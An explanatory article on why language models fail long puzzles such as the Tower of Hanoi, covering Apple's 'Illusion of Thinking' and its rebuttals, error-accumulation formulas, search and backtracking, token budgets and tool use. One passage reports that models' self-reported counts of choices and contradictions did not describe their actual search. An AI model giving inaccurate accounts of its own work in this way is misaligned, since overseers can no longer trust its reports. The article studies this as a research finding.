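In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player has to move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves.

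The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is long, but finding it takes almost no search. For example, to find which disk to move at step 12, a player can write 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Another fixed pattern gives the peg it moves to.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, estimate that a model needs about 12 tokens to write each move.

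| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 372 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 98,292 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 393,204 |

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The others involve getting pairs of people safely across a river in a small boat, jumping checkers, and stacking blocks. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with limits of up to 64,000 tokens. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero above a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but never with ten. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy reached zero, the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle hardly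 helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper that lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argued that solving the largest towers takes more text than the models could write, and that some models stopped early to keep the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river puzzles have no solution. With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can cross safely, but Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure.

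Both objections are correct, but neither explains the whole collapse. At an estimated 12 tokens per move, the answer alone first exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 disks. A model that writes every move in both its reasoning and its answer runs out of tokens at 12 disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at ten. It also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, even though that version can be solved in 11 crossings.

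The river puzzle also shows that length isn't the only difficulty. The same model could write the 31 moves for five disks but couldn't find 11 safe crossings, perhaps because the crossings require a search or because training texts contain fewer examples of them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small transformers on versions of all four puzzles with sizes 1 to 7. The best of them solved 81% of stacking problems with sizes 8 to 10. None of the transformers solved any river puzzles, even at the sizes used in training.

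Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi but gave the models the binary rule, so they didn't have to work out a method. They asked for the first moves of a ten-disk solution and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors that build up over a long text, not to a failure of reasoning.

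### How errors build up

If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, all T steps are right with probability

(1 − e)^T

For an even chance of completing 200,000 steps, e must be below about 3.5 in a million. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue that autoregressive models are doomed. In his version, e is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and the text can't return to that set.

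The usual reply is that a model can check and repair its work. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and the model checks each step, catches 99 of every 100 errors and redoes the steps it rejects. About one error in 10,000 steps remains, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004% to 90%. A second check, if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, leaves about one error in a million steps, which gives an 82% chance of completing 200,000 steps correctly. The number of checks per step needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the task's length.

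In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that their system, which also used repeated votes, had made all 1,048,575 moves for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. Each call to a language model handled one move, and the system accepted a move only when it was several votes ahead of any other.

This works well for the Tower of Hanoi because the model usually finds the right move at each step. In a search, a step can follow all the rules and still lead to a dead end. In backtracking on a hard 3-SAT formula, for example, the contradiction may appear only many steps after the wrong choice, so checking each step as it comes doesn't reveal the mistake.

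Raju and Netrapalli question the assumption that errors are independent. They found that (1 − e)^T fits real models poorly, and propose a different explanation:

1. At each step, attention gives a little weight to tokens that don't matter.
2. The text repeats a few kinds of token, such as digits, so these small errors tend to push in the same direction. The total error grows in proportion to the length c of the task.
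3. The model writes a wrong token only if the total error crosses a threshold.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula for accuracy becomes

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The table compares this with independent errors, with both set to give 50% accuracy at a length of 100.

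| Length | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | above 99.99% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

In their model, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly as tasks get longer. The graph looks like the collapse Apple reported, even though the procedure is the same at every length.

They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying numbers and the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well in nearly every case. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt required a particular algorithm, the formula fitted addition too, so the model may have been switching between methods without that instruction.

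A version in which the small errors don't reinforce each other fits about as well, so the good fit doesn't establish the cause, though this version requires larger values of q that are harder to interpret. Raju and Netrapalli found practical support for the explanation when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, which should help attention find the right digit. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

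Each of the eight tasks can be done by following a fixed procedure, so the formula predicts how reliably a model carries out a long calculation, but not whether the model will solve a puzzle that needs a search.

### Searching, guessing and getting lost

Models get some answers right by guessing. Pati and colleagues require a model to give a solution if one exists, which shows how often it answers "yes" without having found one. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 79.0% of the harder problems, but its whole answer, including any solution, was right in only 66.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking, the figures were 72.0% and 18.5%.

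Zhang and colleagues asked models to report how many choices they had made and how many contradictions they had reached. A solver makes the most choices near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables, but the numbers the models reported did not peak there. The reports therefore don't describe a search like a solver's. They are also weak evidence about what the models did, because a model can make up such a number.

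Longer reasoning texts contain real attempts at search. *LongReasonArena* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ on a puzzle that asks whether the letters of a word form a connected path through a grid. A program solves this by following a path and backtracking when the next letter is missing. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily as words got longer, and it struggled with searches 20 letters deep. In many failed attempts, it left alternatives untried or kept checking the same part of the grid. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a looped model also backtracked internally, without writing out its reasoning, in 32% of cases.

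*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) explains why unsystematic search fails on deep problems. Given enough steps, a systematic search is certain to find a solution because it tries every branch. A model that wanders can miss the only branch that leads to a solution and never return to it. If it overlooks the right branch 5% of the time at each level, it reaches a solution 20 levels deep 36% of the time, and one 60 levels deep only 5% of the time. On shallow puzzles, or those with many solutions, such a model can look almost as good as a systematic one.

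### How much models write as puzzles get harder

Apple found that models reason less on the hardest puzzles, and newer tests show the same effect on some puzzles but not all. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* gives the average number of tokens GPT-5 wrote for logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Each entry below is an average over five puzzles, with the number solved in brackets.

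| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 2,319 (5) | 5,098 (5) | 13,840 (5) | 40,030 (0) |
| Light Up | 1,657 (5) | 7,587 (5) | 16,346 (5) | 29,066 (0) |
| Dominosa | 1,317 (5) | 10,460 (5) | 39,934 (5) | 21,611 (0) |
| Mosaic | 1,206 (5) | 3,708 (5) | 21,926 (4) | 8,904 (0) |
| Galaxies | 8,991 (5) | 21,186 (2) | 17,833 (0) | 5,402 (0) |

Across ten kinds of puzzle, including these five, GPT-5 solved 33 of 50 at the normal level and 4 of 50 at the hard level. It wrote less on the hard puzzles than on the normal ones for six kinds, and more for the other four. On Galaxies it seems to have stopped too early. But it wrote the most on the hard Keen puzzles and still solved none, so writing too little can't explain all the failures.

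Verma measured the same thing on formulas, using Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model with 550 billion parameters. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the model typically wrote 8,385 tokens on the tangled networks and 9,998 on the ladders, although the ladders are easier for a solver. With larger formulas and twice the limit, the token counts for the two types did not clearly differ.

Nemotron used the most tokens on unsatisfiable random formulas. All 28 runs that gave an answer reached the limit, and hardly any were right, while it answered every satisfiable random formula correctly. One likely reason is that a single working assignment proves a formula satisfiable, while proving it unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment. A solver can still do this quickly for these formulas, so Nemotron apparently lacks an equally good method.

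### Writing a program or calling a solver

In replying to Apple, Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Several models wrote a correct program in fewer than 5,000 tokens, and running it is enough for someone who only wants the moves. These models clearly knew the method, so Apple's test had measured how reliably models can carry it out move by move.

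Srivastava and colleagues measured how much models depend on tools across 44 kinds of task, leaving out puzzles whose answers would exceed a model's output limit. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version.

Tools don't remove every error. With Python and solvers, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 94.2% of Pati and colleagues' harder problems, but only 80.9% of its complete answers passed the check. Models also need enough rounds of tool use to correct their code. When Pati and colleagues recalculated the scores with four rounds instead of eight, some scores fell by up to 37 percentage points.

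A few models gained almost nothing from tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved only from 39.5% to 41.3% on the harder problems and fell from 82.7% to 71.8% on the easier ones. It had the same solvers as GPT-5.5, but a solver helps only if the model can state the problem correctly, run the code and submit the result before its rounds run out.
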